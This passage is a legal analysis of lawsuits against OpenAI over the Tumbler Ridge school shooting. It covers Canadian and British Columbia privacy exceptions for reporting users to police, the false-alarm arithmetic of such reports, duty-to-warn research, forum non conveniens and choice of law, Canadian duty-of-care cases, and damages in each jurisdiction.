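Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally requires consent before a company discloses someone's personal information. Its emergency exception, in section 7(3)(e), permits disclosure to a person who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Unlike the American exception, it does not depend on which country's police receive the information. But if the person the information is about is alive, the company must inform them of the disclosure in writing without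 delay. OpenAI would have had to tell Van Rootselaar in writing that it had reported her, which might have led her to hide her plans or weapons.

Section 7(3)(d) avoids that problem. It lets a company disclose information to a government institution, including the RCMP, on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. It requires no emergency and no immediate letter to the user. OpenAI could have argued that violent fantasies are not a crime and that nothing showed one was about to happen. The exception fits much better if, as the plaintiffs allege, trained reviewers saw a credible threat against real people.

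British Columbia has its own privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act. Michael Harvey, the province's privacy commissioner, described consent as its basic premise in a speech in October (Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*). The Act also allows disclosure without consent in compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety, but the organization must mail a notice to the last known address of the person whose information it discloses.

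OpenAI therefore probably could have lawfully warned the RCMP under both countries' laws, though it might have had to limit what it sent or go through the FBI. But the Texas court in *Thapar v. Zezulka* refused to infer a psychiatrist's duty to warn from a legal permission to disclose, and the same reasoning would apply to a software company.

### British Columbia's privacy investigation

According to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the commissioner's investigation of OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate given that the replies may influence behaviour. The commissioner is not investigating OpenAI because it failed to call the police. The investigation bears more on the claim that ChatGPT made the shooter more dangerous than on the claim that OpenAI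 should have reported her.

After the press linked ChatGPT to the killings, the commissioner's office first asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices, and about the shooter's interactions with its applications. The office says OpenAI did not comply. In June the office opened a formal investigation, and in September it ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order. OIPC's *Newsroom*, which lists the office's announcements, dates the news of the challenge to 27 October.

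OpenAI was thus citing British Columbia's privacy law in San Francisco as a reason to keep the chats secret, while fighting an order from the regulator that enforces that law. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can respect a law and still think a regulator has asked for too much. If OpenAI's objection is that the commissioner has no power over an American company, a 2024 ruling counts against it. In that case, a judge of the same court upheld the commissioner's authority over Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of people's faces from the internet.

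### Was privacy a pretext?

OpenAI says it limits referrals because police visits can harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. O'Leary wrote about protecting the "vast majority" who use ChatGPT responsibly, and Kwon told Bond that the company's teams try to find warning signs of violence while protecting privacy. The plaintiffs in *M.G. v. Altman* argue that privacy was a pretext and that executives wanted to protect the company's image. Edelson told Bond that Lehane was worried about the political and public relations fallout if the matter became public.

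A user loses much more when chats go to the police than when OpenAI's staff read them, because police can search a home and take someone into custody, while OpenAI can only close an account. One argument for the plaintiffs, that the shooter had little privacy left to protect because staff had already read the conversations, is therefore only partly right. Some users also object to the reading itself. Two have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

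OpenAI's conduct since the attack gives the plaintiffs somewhat better support. The company refused to share the chats with the province, Weichel reported, and then fought to keep them sealed. By then the shooter was dead, and disclosure would mainly have hurt OpenAI. But companies facing lawsuits usually resist disclosure, so this conduct is weak evidence of what executives were thinking in June 2025.

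An executive worried only about publicity might also have chosen to call the RCMP. The call would probably have stayed confidential, whereas a massacre by a user OpenAI had already banned was certain to become news. The plaintiffs can reply that executives may have feared losing customers if people learned that OpenAI reports ChatGPT users to the police. Without the company's records, either account is plausible.

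Tim Marple, who had left OpenAI's investigations team before the flag, offers a more general explanation. He told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are the people who make money from the technology. Such a conflict of interest can distort a decision even when everyone involved believes the reasons they give, so Marple's remarks are better evidence for outside regulation than for the claim that somebody lied.

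The plaintiffs do not have to prove a pretext to win a negligence claim, since an honest decision can still be careless. They would need to prove something close to a pretext to get punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The most useful evidence would be what executives wrote at the time and whether OpenAI had referred similar accounts to the police in the months before.

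### How many reports would be wrong?

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI's staff review 10,000 accounts for possible violence, ten might belong to people who will later attack someone. A fairly strict test catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990 users, while a looser test catches all ten but wrongly flags 30% of the rest.

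| | Stricter test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 9 | 10 |
| Other people reported | About 500 | About 3,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8% | 10 ÷ 3,007 ≈ 0.3% |
| Wrong reports for each right one | About 55 | About 300 |

The stricter test clears 95% of harmless users, but because there are 999 of them for every dangerous one, more than 98% of its reports are about harmless users. The majority in *Thompson* used nearly the same arithmetic when it refused to require warnings about released offenders.

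The choice between the tests depends on what the looser one adds, which is one more attacker found and about 2,500 more reports to police. If officers prevented one attack for every four future attackers reported to them, the looser test would produce about 10,000 extra reports for each additional attack prevented. That might still be worthwhile if a report led only to a quiet check of police records, but it would be much harder to defend if officers visited someone's home after every report.

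The plaintiffs' narrower duty, limited to accounts that staff had recommended for referral, should produce far fewer false alarms. Suppose investigators recheck the 509 accounts flagged by the stricter test, identify eight of the nine attackers, and clear 95% of the others. They would then report eight attackers and about 25 other people, so nearly a quarter of the reports would be right.

This second result is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the investigators' mistakes are independent of the first test's, but both rely on the same text, and a convincing piece of fiction may fool both. Liability could also distort the recommendations. It could push reviewers to recommend more referrals, and a cautious executive might ask the team to put fewer recommendations in writing.

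#### OpenAI's referral figures

OpenAI announced about 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026. O'Leary mentions hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral for every million users. Police across several countries could handle that many, which is evidence against any suggestion that the revised criteria have already overwhelmed them with reports.

But it can't show how accurate the referrals were. If they were only as accurate as the stricter test in the example, three or four of the 200 would concern future attackers. If investigators had screened them as well as in the second calculation, the number would be closer to fifty. Outsiders could tell which is more likely only if OpenAI published how many accounts its staff reviewed and what police found when they followed up. Even then, police can rarely know whether a person they visited would otherwise have attacked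 someone.

### What a false report can do

An unnecessary police visit is sometimes only embarrassing, but it can end in death. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, went to check on the welfare of Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman from British Columbia, and shot her dead. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife. Nobody had reported her as dangerous to others. Officers responding to a company's warning that someone is planning a shooting may be more frightened than that officer was.

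People with mental illnesses would probably bear much of this risk, since they are likely to tell a chatbot about disturbing thoughts, including unwanted ones they have no wish to act on. A teenager who writes horror stories might also attract attention. In either case, a record of the report could matter long after the visit, for instance if the person applies for a job that requires a police check.

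Technology companies already report suspected child sexual abuse material, and they make mistakes even with human reviewers. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, *The New York Times* reported the following year. Child sexual abuse material is usually easier to recognise than a sincere plan for violence, so reports about violence would probably be wrong more often.

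### What happened when therapists had to warn

Justice Clark's prediction in *Tarasoff* that the duty would increase violence is one of the few claims in this debate that researchers have tried to test. The best-known attempt is the economist Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2014). American states adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and only some made warnings mandatory. Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that adopted mandatory laws with changes elsewhere, controlling for stable differences between states and trends common to all of them. He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%.

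Edwards suggested two ways this could happen. Patients who know a therapist may report them might stay away from treatment or keep quiet about violent thoughts. Therapists worried about liability might avoid the patients most likely to become violent. Both are plausible and resemble what Clark had feared.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. Researchers often attribute only about 4% of violence in the United States to serious mental illness. If that held for homicide, a 5% rise in all killings would mean the laws had more than doubled the killings connected with such illness. This comparison is rough, because people without a serious illness also see therapists, but even a large change in therapy should have a small effect on a state's total homicides.

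The design has other weaknesses. Many states adopted their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was raising homicides much more in some places than in others. If states with mandatory laws were hit harder, the laws' estimated effect could include murders that had nothing to do with therapy. The data cover whole states and do not show whether any of the killers had seen a therapist. Researchers also have to sort messy combinations of statutes and court rulings into categories, and as the history of California's section 43.92 shows, lawyers can disagree about whether a state's duty is mandatory. The study is a reason to take Clark's concern seriously, but it is not strong evidence that the laws caused deaths.

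Surveys of clinicians have produced mixed results. In *Where the Public Peril Begins* (1978), Toni Pryor Wise surveyed Californian therapists soon after the ruling. Many said they felt more anxious when patients talked about violence, and some said patients had become reluctant to discuss it. Only a minority of the therapists contacted had replied, and those who disliked the ruling had more reason to reply.

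Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed nearly 3,000 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers for *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984). The therapists knew the case well but often wrongly thought it required them to warn the victim, when it required only reasonable care. If chatbot companies had a similar duty, their staff would also act on what they believed the law required, and their legal departments could easily turn a flexible duty into a rule that they must always warn.

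In a smaller study with more encouraging results, Renée Binder and Dale McNiel interviewed 46 trainee psychiatrists at one university in 1996. Almost half had warned a potential victim, and in most cases they thought the warning had done little harm to their relationship with the patient or had even improved it. But the trainees may have judged their own decisions generously, and patients who left treatment could not give their own accounts.

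None of this applies directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not treat anyone, so a user who stops confiding in ChatGPT does not necessarily lose any care, and might even talk to a doctor instead. But a person planning violence can also switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors, including one running on a home computer, and then no company could report anything.

### Privacy objections and the victims' replies

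Civil-liberties groups made many of the current objections in 2015, when the US Senate considered requiring internet companies to report apparent terrorist activity. They argued that companies would report lawful speech to avoid trouble, and that users would censor themselves. Technology companies also raised concerns about overreporting. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the measure, and Congress never enacted it.

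Some evidence supports the fear of self-censorship. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that readers viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism much less often after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013. Harvey cited a survey in which three-quarters of Canadians were less willing to share personal information with organisations than five years earlier. That survey was about privacy in general, though, and people may behave differently with a chatbot they use every day.

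In the United States, the Fourth Amendment also complicates a duty to report. It restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own. If a law forced OpenAI to search everyone's conversations for threats, a court could treat OpenAI as the government's agent and might exclude the evidence the company found. A law that only required OpenAI to report what it had already discovered would carry less of this risk.

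The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI could have reported this one account without searching anyone else's messages. They have also shown some concern for privacy by asking Judge Corley to redact the sexual content in the shooter's chats.

Research on school attacks also supports the case for reporting. The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) covers 67 foiled plots against American schools. The plotters had often told others what they intended, and classmates were the people most likely to report them. A teenager who once confided in friends may now confide in ChatGPT, where only OpenAI can pass on the warning. But because the study covers only foiled plots, it cannot show how many similar reports led nowhere.

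### Laws that would require a report

Lawmakers could impose a duty to report even if the plaintiffs lose. According to The Gentle Light, an unsigned news summary, Solomon and Marc Miller, the federal ministers for artificial intelligence and heritage, met OpenAI after the shooting and said that discussions about online-safety legislation were continuing, but gave no timetable. In September, Marple told Bond that there was nothing close to a meaningful system of independent regulation.

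California already had two AI safety laws in force when the attack happened. Neither would have required OpenAI to report the shooter:

- SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents involve matters like a stolen model or a catastrophe caused by one. A single user's plan for a school shooting would not normally qualify.
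- SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including a referral to a crisis service. It concerns danger to the user and does not require a call to the police.

The European Union goes further in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are only "likely to take place", so the threat need not be imminent. The law would not have covered a user in British Columbia, and it is unclear whether its hosting rules apply to private chats with ChatGPT.

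The laws on child sexual abuse material are the closest North American model. Both Canada and the United States require online services to report such material once they know about it, but neither requires them to look for it. A similar law on violence would reduce the constitutional risk, but it would still give services a reason to stop monitoring, which worries Lior.

A statute could deal with false alarms better than a negligence verdict can. If the only penalty is for failing to report, companies will report too much, since the user and the police bear the consequences of each mistake. Lawmakers could limit the duty to credible threats that staff have reviewed, protect companies that report in good faith, and send reports to a specialist unit that checks them before any officer visits. They could also require companies to publish how many of their reports proved useful. A judge deciding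 a negligence claim can define the duty narrowly, but cannot set up that unit or require every chatbot company to publish regular statistics.

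## California law or British Columbia law

Judge Corley could end the California lawsuits without deciding whether *Tarasoff* applies to a chatbot company, because the doctrine of forum non conveniens allows a judge to decline a case that a court in another country is better placed to hear. If she keeps the cases, she may have to decide whether California or British Columbia law governs each disputed issue. A British Columbia court would almost certainly apply its own law. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994) that the law of the place where a wrong occurred normally governs, and the shootings were in Tumbler Ridge.

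### Which court should hear the cases

The burden is on OpenAI. According to Freshfields, an international law firm, the defendant must first show that the foreign court is an adequate alternative, and then that practical and public considerations, on balance, favour that court.

The first step should be easy, since Gebala's family has already sued OpenAI in British Columbia. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) reports that in that lawsuit, filed before the California one, Gebala, her mother and her sister called ChatGPT the shooter's "pseudo-therapist". *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Knight, 2026) reports that when their lawyers filed the April suits, they said they were withdrawing the Canadian one. The family could probably file again, because British Columbia generally gives people two years to sue, and longer for children,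 and American judges usually dismiss a case on this ground only if the defendant agrees to accept the foreign court's authority.

In Ontario, where news publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, the company took a different view of Canadian courts and argued that the case belonged in the United States. In November 2025, a judge refused to send it there. A company can reasonably prefer different courts for different disputes. The ruling also helps OpenAI in one way, because it shows that a Canadian court will hear a case against the company.

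The second step is a closer call. TLBlog's *Transnational Employment Disputes and Forum Non Conveniens* lists the practical factors in one recent American ruling, including access to evidence, ways to compel unwilling witnesses to take part, and cost. In its motions, OpenAI stresses the witnesses in British Columbia. Weichel reported that the company also argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". According to MLex, it further argues that the lawsuits would overlap with Canada's "ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". These points are most persuasive on causation.

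The plaintiffs' Vancouver law firm declined to comment on the motions when Weichel asked. Its best argument against them is that the evidence about duty and breach is in California. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the plaintiffs need to question the people who reviewed the account and the executives who allegedly overruled them. In British Columbia, a plaintiff can normally question only one representative of a company before trial, while the US federal rules allow ten depositions without special permission. The Canadian Press reported that Judge Corley has also called ChatGPT's replies to the shooter a central issue, and most of the evidence about ChatGPT's design is probably in California too.

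She could decide either way under the precedents. *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) arose from a plane crash in Scotland that killed Scottish passengers, whose estates sued the American manufacturers in the United States. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, holding that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's, and that less generous foreign law should normally count for little unless the remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. The Court also gave weight to the manufacturers' inability to bring the Scottish companies they blamed into the American case. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the RCMP, because Canada's sovereign immunity would probably prevent the company from making the force share the cost in California.

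The Ninth Circuit went further in *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), which arose from a plane crash in New Zealand. New Zealand compensates accident victims through a public scheme and bars most lawsuits for damages, but the court still considered New Zealand an adequate alternative forum. British Columbia's limits on damages are therefore unlikely to keep the cases in California, even though those limits are the main reason the plaintiffs have given for suing there.

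A recent case from another circuit also helps OpenAI. Scarlett Pavlovich sued the writer Neil Gaiman in Wisconsin, where he had moved, alleging that he had repeatedly sexually assaulted her in New Zealand. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of her suit in *Pavlovich v. Gaiman*, which FindLaw reproduces. TLBlog's *Seventh Circuit Upholds Dismissal of TVPRA Claims Against Neil Gaiman* points out that the judges treated New Zealand's interest in applying its own law as a reason to defer to its courts. OpenAI invites Judge Corley to reason the same way by referring to "significant issues of British Columbia law." But the assaults Pavlovich alleged took place in New Zealand, whereas OpenAI presumably decided in San Francisco not to call the police.

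The plaintiffs can cite *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000), which does bind her. Baseball players from the Dominican Republic sued the San Francisco Giants in the same federal district over sexual abuse by one of the team's scouts. The trial judge dismissed the case in favour of Dominican courts, but the Ninth Circuit reversed and described the doctrine as an exceptional tool that judges should use sparingly.

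### The province chose California too

OpenAI relies heavily on British Columbia's interest in hearing the cases in its own courts, but three days after Weichel reported on its motions, the province filed its own suit in San Francisco. It is hard for OpenAI to argue that American proceedings intrude on British Columbia's institutions when the government that runs the schools and hospitals has asked an American judge to examine what happened. Eby had said the province would join the litigation as long as this did not interfere with the families' access to justice, according to The Canadian Press. CJDC-TV's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that government officials expected the two sets of cases to run in parallel.

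The province is also a plaintiff with its own money at stake. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, by kylaleelawyer, reports that Sharma compared the lawsuit to the province's litigation against opioid manufacturers, which seeks to recover public costs. The province may therefore have chosen the court where it expects to recover the most. The province also can't speak for the RCMP, which is a federal force.

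An American judge has overruled a foreign government's choice to sue in the United States before. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Indian government sued Union Carbide, the American parent company, in New York and argued that India's courts could not handle the litigation. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India anyway. But an Indian subsidiary had run the plant and most of the evidence was in India, while the main decision in the Tumbler Ridge cases was OpenAI's own. The province's suit probably helps the families stay in California, but it doesn't guarantee that they can.

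### Which law a California court would apply

A federal court follows the choice-of-law rules of the state in which it sits. Under California's rules, the judge asks whether California and British Columbia law differ on the disputed issue and, if so, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law. If both do, she applies the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if the other's law applied. She does this separately for each issue, so she could apply one place's law to duty and the other's to damages.

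*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) suggests that the plaintiffs could get damages under California law. The family of a Mexican man who had died in a California car accident sued Californian defendants, who wanted the court to apply Mexico's low limit on damages. The Supreme Court of California refused, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californians from paying its own residents. British Columbia may likewise have no interest in protecting OpenAI from paying the province's residents, particularly now that the province is suing the company. OpenAI can answer that the accident in *Hurtado*, unlike the shooting, happened in California.

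OpenAI would rely on *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which a man who had breathed asbestos near a boiler in Oklahoma fell ill decades later in California. The court applied an Oklahoma law that barred his claim against the boiler's out-of-state manufacturer, explaining that a place usually has the main interest in regulating conduct within its borders. The result helps OpenAI more than that principle does, because the plaintiffs complain most about a decision by a company in San Francisco.

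The plaintiffs might prefer British Columbia's law on duty if it proved more generous, and *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976) would support applying it. A Nevada casino had served alcohol to Californians until they were drunk, and they injured a motorcyclist after driving back into California. The casino was liable under California law but not under Nevada law. The court applied California law because the casino had sought customers there. OpenAI similarly offered ChatGPT to customers in British Columbia. If the plaintiffs won on both issues, British Columbia law would govern duty and California law would govern damages. OpenAI would object that neither place's lawmakers had chosen that combination.

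### How a Canadian court would decide whether there was a duty

Canadian judges first ask whether earlier cases have recognised a duty in the same kind of relationship. If not, they use the *Anns/Cooper* test, named after a 1977 English case and *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001). The plaintiff must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that their relationship with the defendant was close and direct enough to make a duty fair ("proximity"). The judge then considers whether wider policy reasons, such as the risk of liability to an unlimited number of people, should rule out a duty.

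In *Cooper*, an investor sued the official who regulated mortgage brokers in British Columbia for failing to suspend a broker or warn investors in time. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the official owed a duty to the public as a whole, not to individual investors. OpenAI could cite the case to argue that knowing about a danger to the public does not create proximity with each person it may harm.

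The safety team's alleged findings would help the plaintiffs show foreseeability, as they do in California. Proximity is harder to show, because neither the people of Tumbler Ridge nor their school had dealt with OpenAI about the shooter's account. The relationship that matters most at this stage is between OpenAI and the victims, so even proof that ChatGPT acted as the shooter's therapist would not be enough by itself.

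Proximity is also harder to show when the defendant's fault was a failure to act. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove home drunk from a New Year's Eve party and crashed into another car, killing one person and leaving Zoe Childs paralysed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty. It described three situations in which Canadian courts had required people to act:

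- The defendant invites people into an obvious risk that it created or controls, as a resort does when it runs a dangerous race on its slopes.
- The defendant supervises and controls a vulnerable person, as a parent or a teacher does.
- The defendant performs a public function or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public, as a bar does.

The plaintiffs' most useful comparison is with a bar. In *Stewart v. Pettie* (1995), the court accepted that a bar can owe a duty to other road users when a customer leaves drunk, even though the bar does not know whom the customer might hit. The judges in *Childs* explained that bars can monitor how much customers drink, profit from selling more and work under strict regulation. OpenAI monitors its users and profits from them, but chatbots had no comparable licensing system. A bar also serves the alcohol that makes its customer dangerous,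 so the comparison is strongest if ChatGPT's replies increased the danger.

*Fullowka v. Pinkerton's* (2010) is closer on the facts. A striking miner at a gold mine in Yellowknife planted a bomb that killed nine men. Their families sued the security company guarding the mine and the territorial government that inspected it. The Supreme Court of Canada found that both owed the miners a duty, even though the killer had acted deliberately, but that neither had been careless enough to be liable. The ruling shows that a Canadian court can impose a duty to prevent someone else's mass killing. But the security company had agreed to protect that mine and the miners relied on it, whereas nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI.

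Policy objections could still defeat the duty. A judge would have to consider the effect on other users' privacy and the number of mistaken reports, much as Judge Corley would under *Rowland*. According to kylaleelawyer, no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty.

### *Smith v. Jones* and the duties of clinicians

*Smith v. Jones* (1999) is the Canadian case that people most often compare with *Tarasoff*. Prosecutors in British Columbia had charged a man with the aggravated sexual assault of a sex worker. His lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, and he told the psychiatrist that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. Lawyer-client privilege, one of the strongest protections for confidential information in Canadian law, covered the conversation. The psychiatrist asked a court whether he could disclose it.

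The Supreme Court of Canada let him disclose what was necessary to protect the public. It told judges to look for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious bodily harm, and imminence. A threat was imminent if it created a sense of urgency, even about a time in the future, and the court did not always require a date. The court treated sex workers in one part of Vancouver as an identifiable group, whereas the majority in *Thompson*, a California case, had held that the children of one neighbourhood were not.

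To argue that it breached no duty, OpenAI could usefully point out that its own test, which required credible and imminent planning, resembles the one in *Smith v. Jones*. But the court set a demanding standard there because it was overriding solicitor-client privilege, which ChatGPT users don't have. The court also permitted the psychiatrist to speak without holding that he had to, and Canadian privacy law likewise only permits companies to disclose information.

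Canadian courts have come close to imposing a *Tarasoff* duty on clinicians, but the Supreme Court of Canada has never done so. In *Wenden v. Trikha* (1991), a psychiatric patient left an Edmonton hospital and injured a woman in a car crash. The Alberta judge thought a psychiatrist could owe a duty to somebody a patient endangers, but dismissed the woman's claim. In *Ahmed v. Stefaniu* (2006), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a jury's verdict against a psychiatrist who had ended a man's involuntary hospital stay weeks before he killed his sister. The appeal concerned carelessness and causation, not whether the psychiatrist owed a duty. The psychiatrist's mistake was also releasing the patient rather than failing to warn anyone.

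In *Toms v. Foster* (1994), the same court held doctors liable for failing to report a patient who was unfit to drive and who then injured a motorcyclist. Ontario's traffic law required that report, but no law required OpenAI to report the shooter. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of British Columbia, has proposed a provincial law that would make companies report such threats, according to kylaleelawyer. Under the reasoning in *Toms*, a law like that could also make it much easier for victims to sue.

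The therapist comparison is therefore probably weaker in Canada than in California, where therapists already have a settled duty that a court could extend. But a Canadian judge does not need to find a special relationship of the kind *Brown* requires, and may accept a broader group of potential victims. Causation would be no easier to prove, because Canadian courts normally apply the "but for" test too.

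### What the choice is worth

John Rice, one of the families' lawyers, told Mach that the damages available in British Columbia are "massively dwarfed" by those in California. Rice's clients would benefit from the larger awards, but the damages available in the two places do differ.

| | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| A survivor's pain and suffering | A cap of about C$475,000 | No general cap |
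| Parents of a child who died | Mainly the financial support they lost | Also the loss of the child's love and companionship |
| Punitive damages | C$1.5 million is the largest Canadian award, according to Rice's firm | No fixed cap, but constitutional limits |
| Jury | Available, but a judge can refuse one in a complex case | A constitutional right in most federal damages claims |
| Legal costs | The loser usually pays part of the winner's | Each side usually pays its own |

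Three Supreme Court of Canada decisions in 1978 set the cap at C$100,000 and allowed it to rise with inflation. The cap does not limit compensation for medical care or lost earnings. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that Gebala has a catastrophic brain injury that will leave her with permanent disabilities. Those losses could therefore be worth far more than C$475,000, even in British Columbia.

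Bereaved parents have more to lose from a move to Canada. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mainly replaces money that the dead person would have provided, and a 12-year-old does not support a family. Rice told Mach that parents can recover "almost nothing" for a child's death. The children's estates cannot claim damages from OpenAI in the province either, the firm said in CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). That also affects punitive damages, because in California a victim's estate can seek them if the victim survived the injury even briefly, but relatives suing for wrongful death cannot.

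Edelson expects to seek more than US$1 billion, CP24 reported. Rice argues that even C$15 million, ten times the Canadian record for punitive damages, would not punish a company that raised over $100 billion in its latest funding round. All seven April suits request a jury and compare OpenAI to Ford, which kept selling the Pinto in the 1970s after its engineers warned that the car could catch fire in a rear-end collision, according to Knight. But a judge could reduce a large jury award. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California jury awarded US$125 million in punitive damages over a Pinto fire, and the trial judge cut the award to US$3.5 million.

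A dismissal in California could also reduce what OpenAI would pay to settle. In the 1980s, the law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers whose cases American judges had dismissed in favour of foreign courts, and found that fewer than 4% of the cases had reached trial abroad. The survey is old and many lawyers did not reply. The Tumbler Ridge families are also better placed than most to start again, because they already have Vancouver lawyers and the support of their provincial government.

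British Columbia could make its courts more attractive to the families by amending the Family Compensation Act. The amendment would have to apply to deaths that have already happened, which Canadian law can allow. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a British Columbia statute that let the province sue tobacco companies for health costs going back decades.
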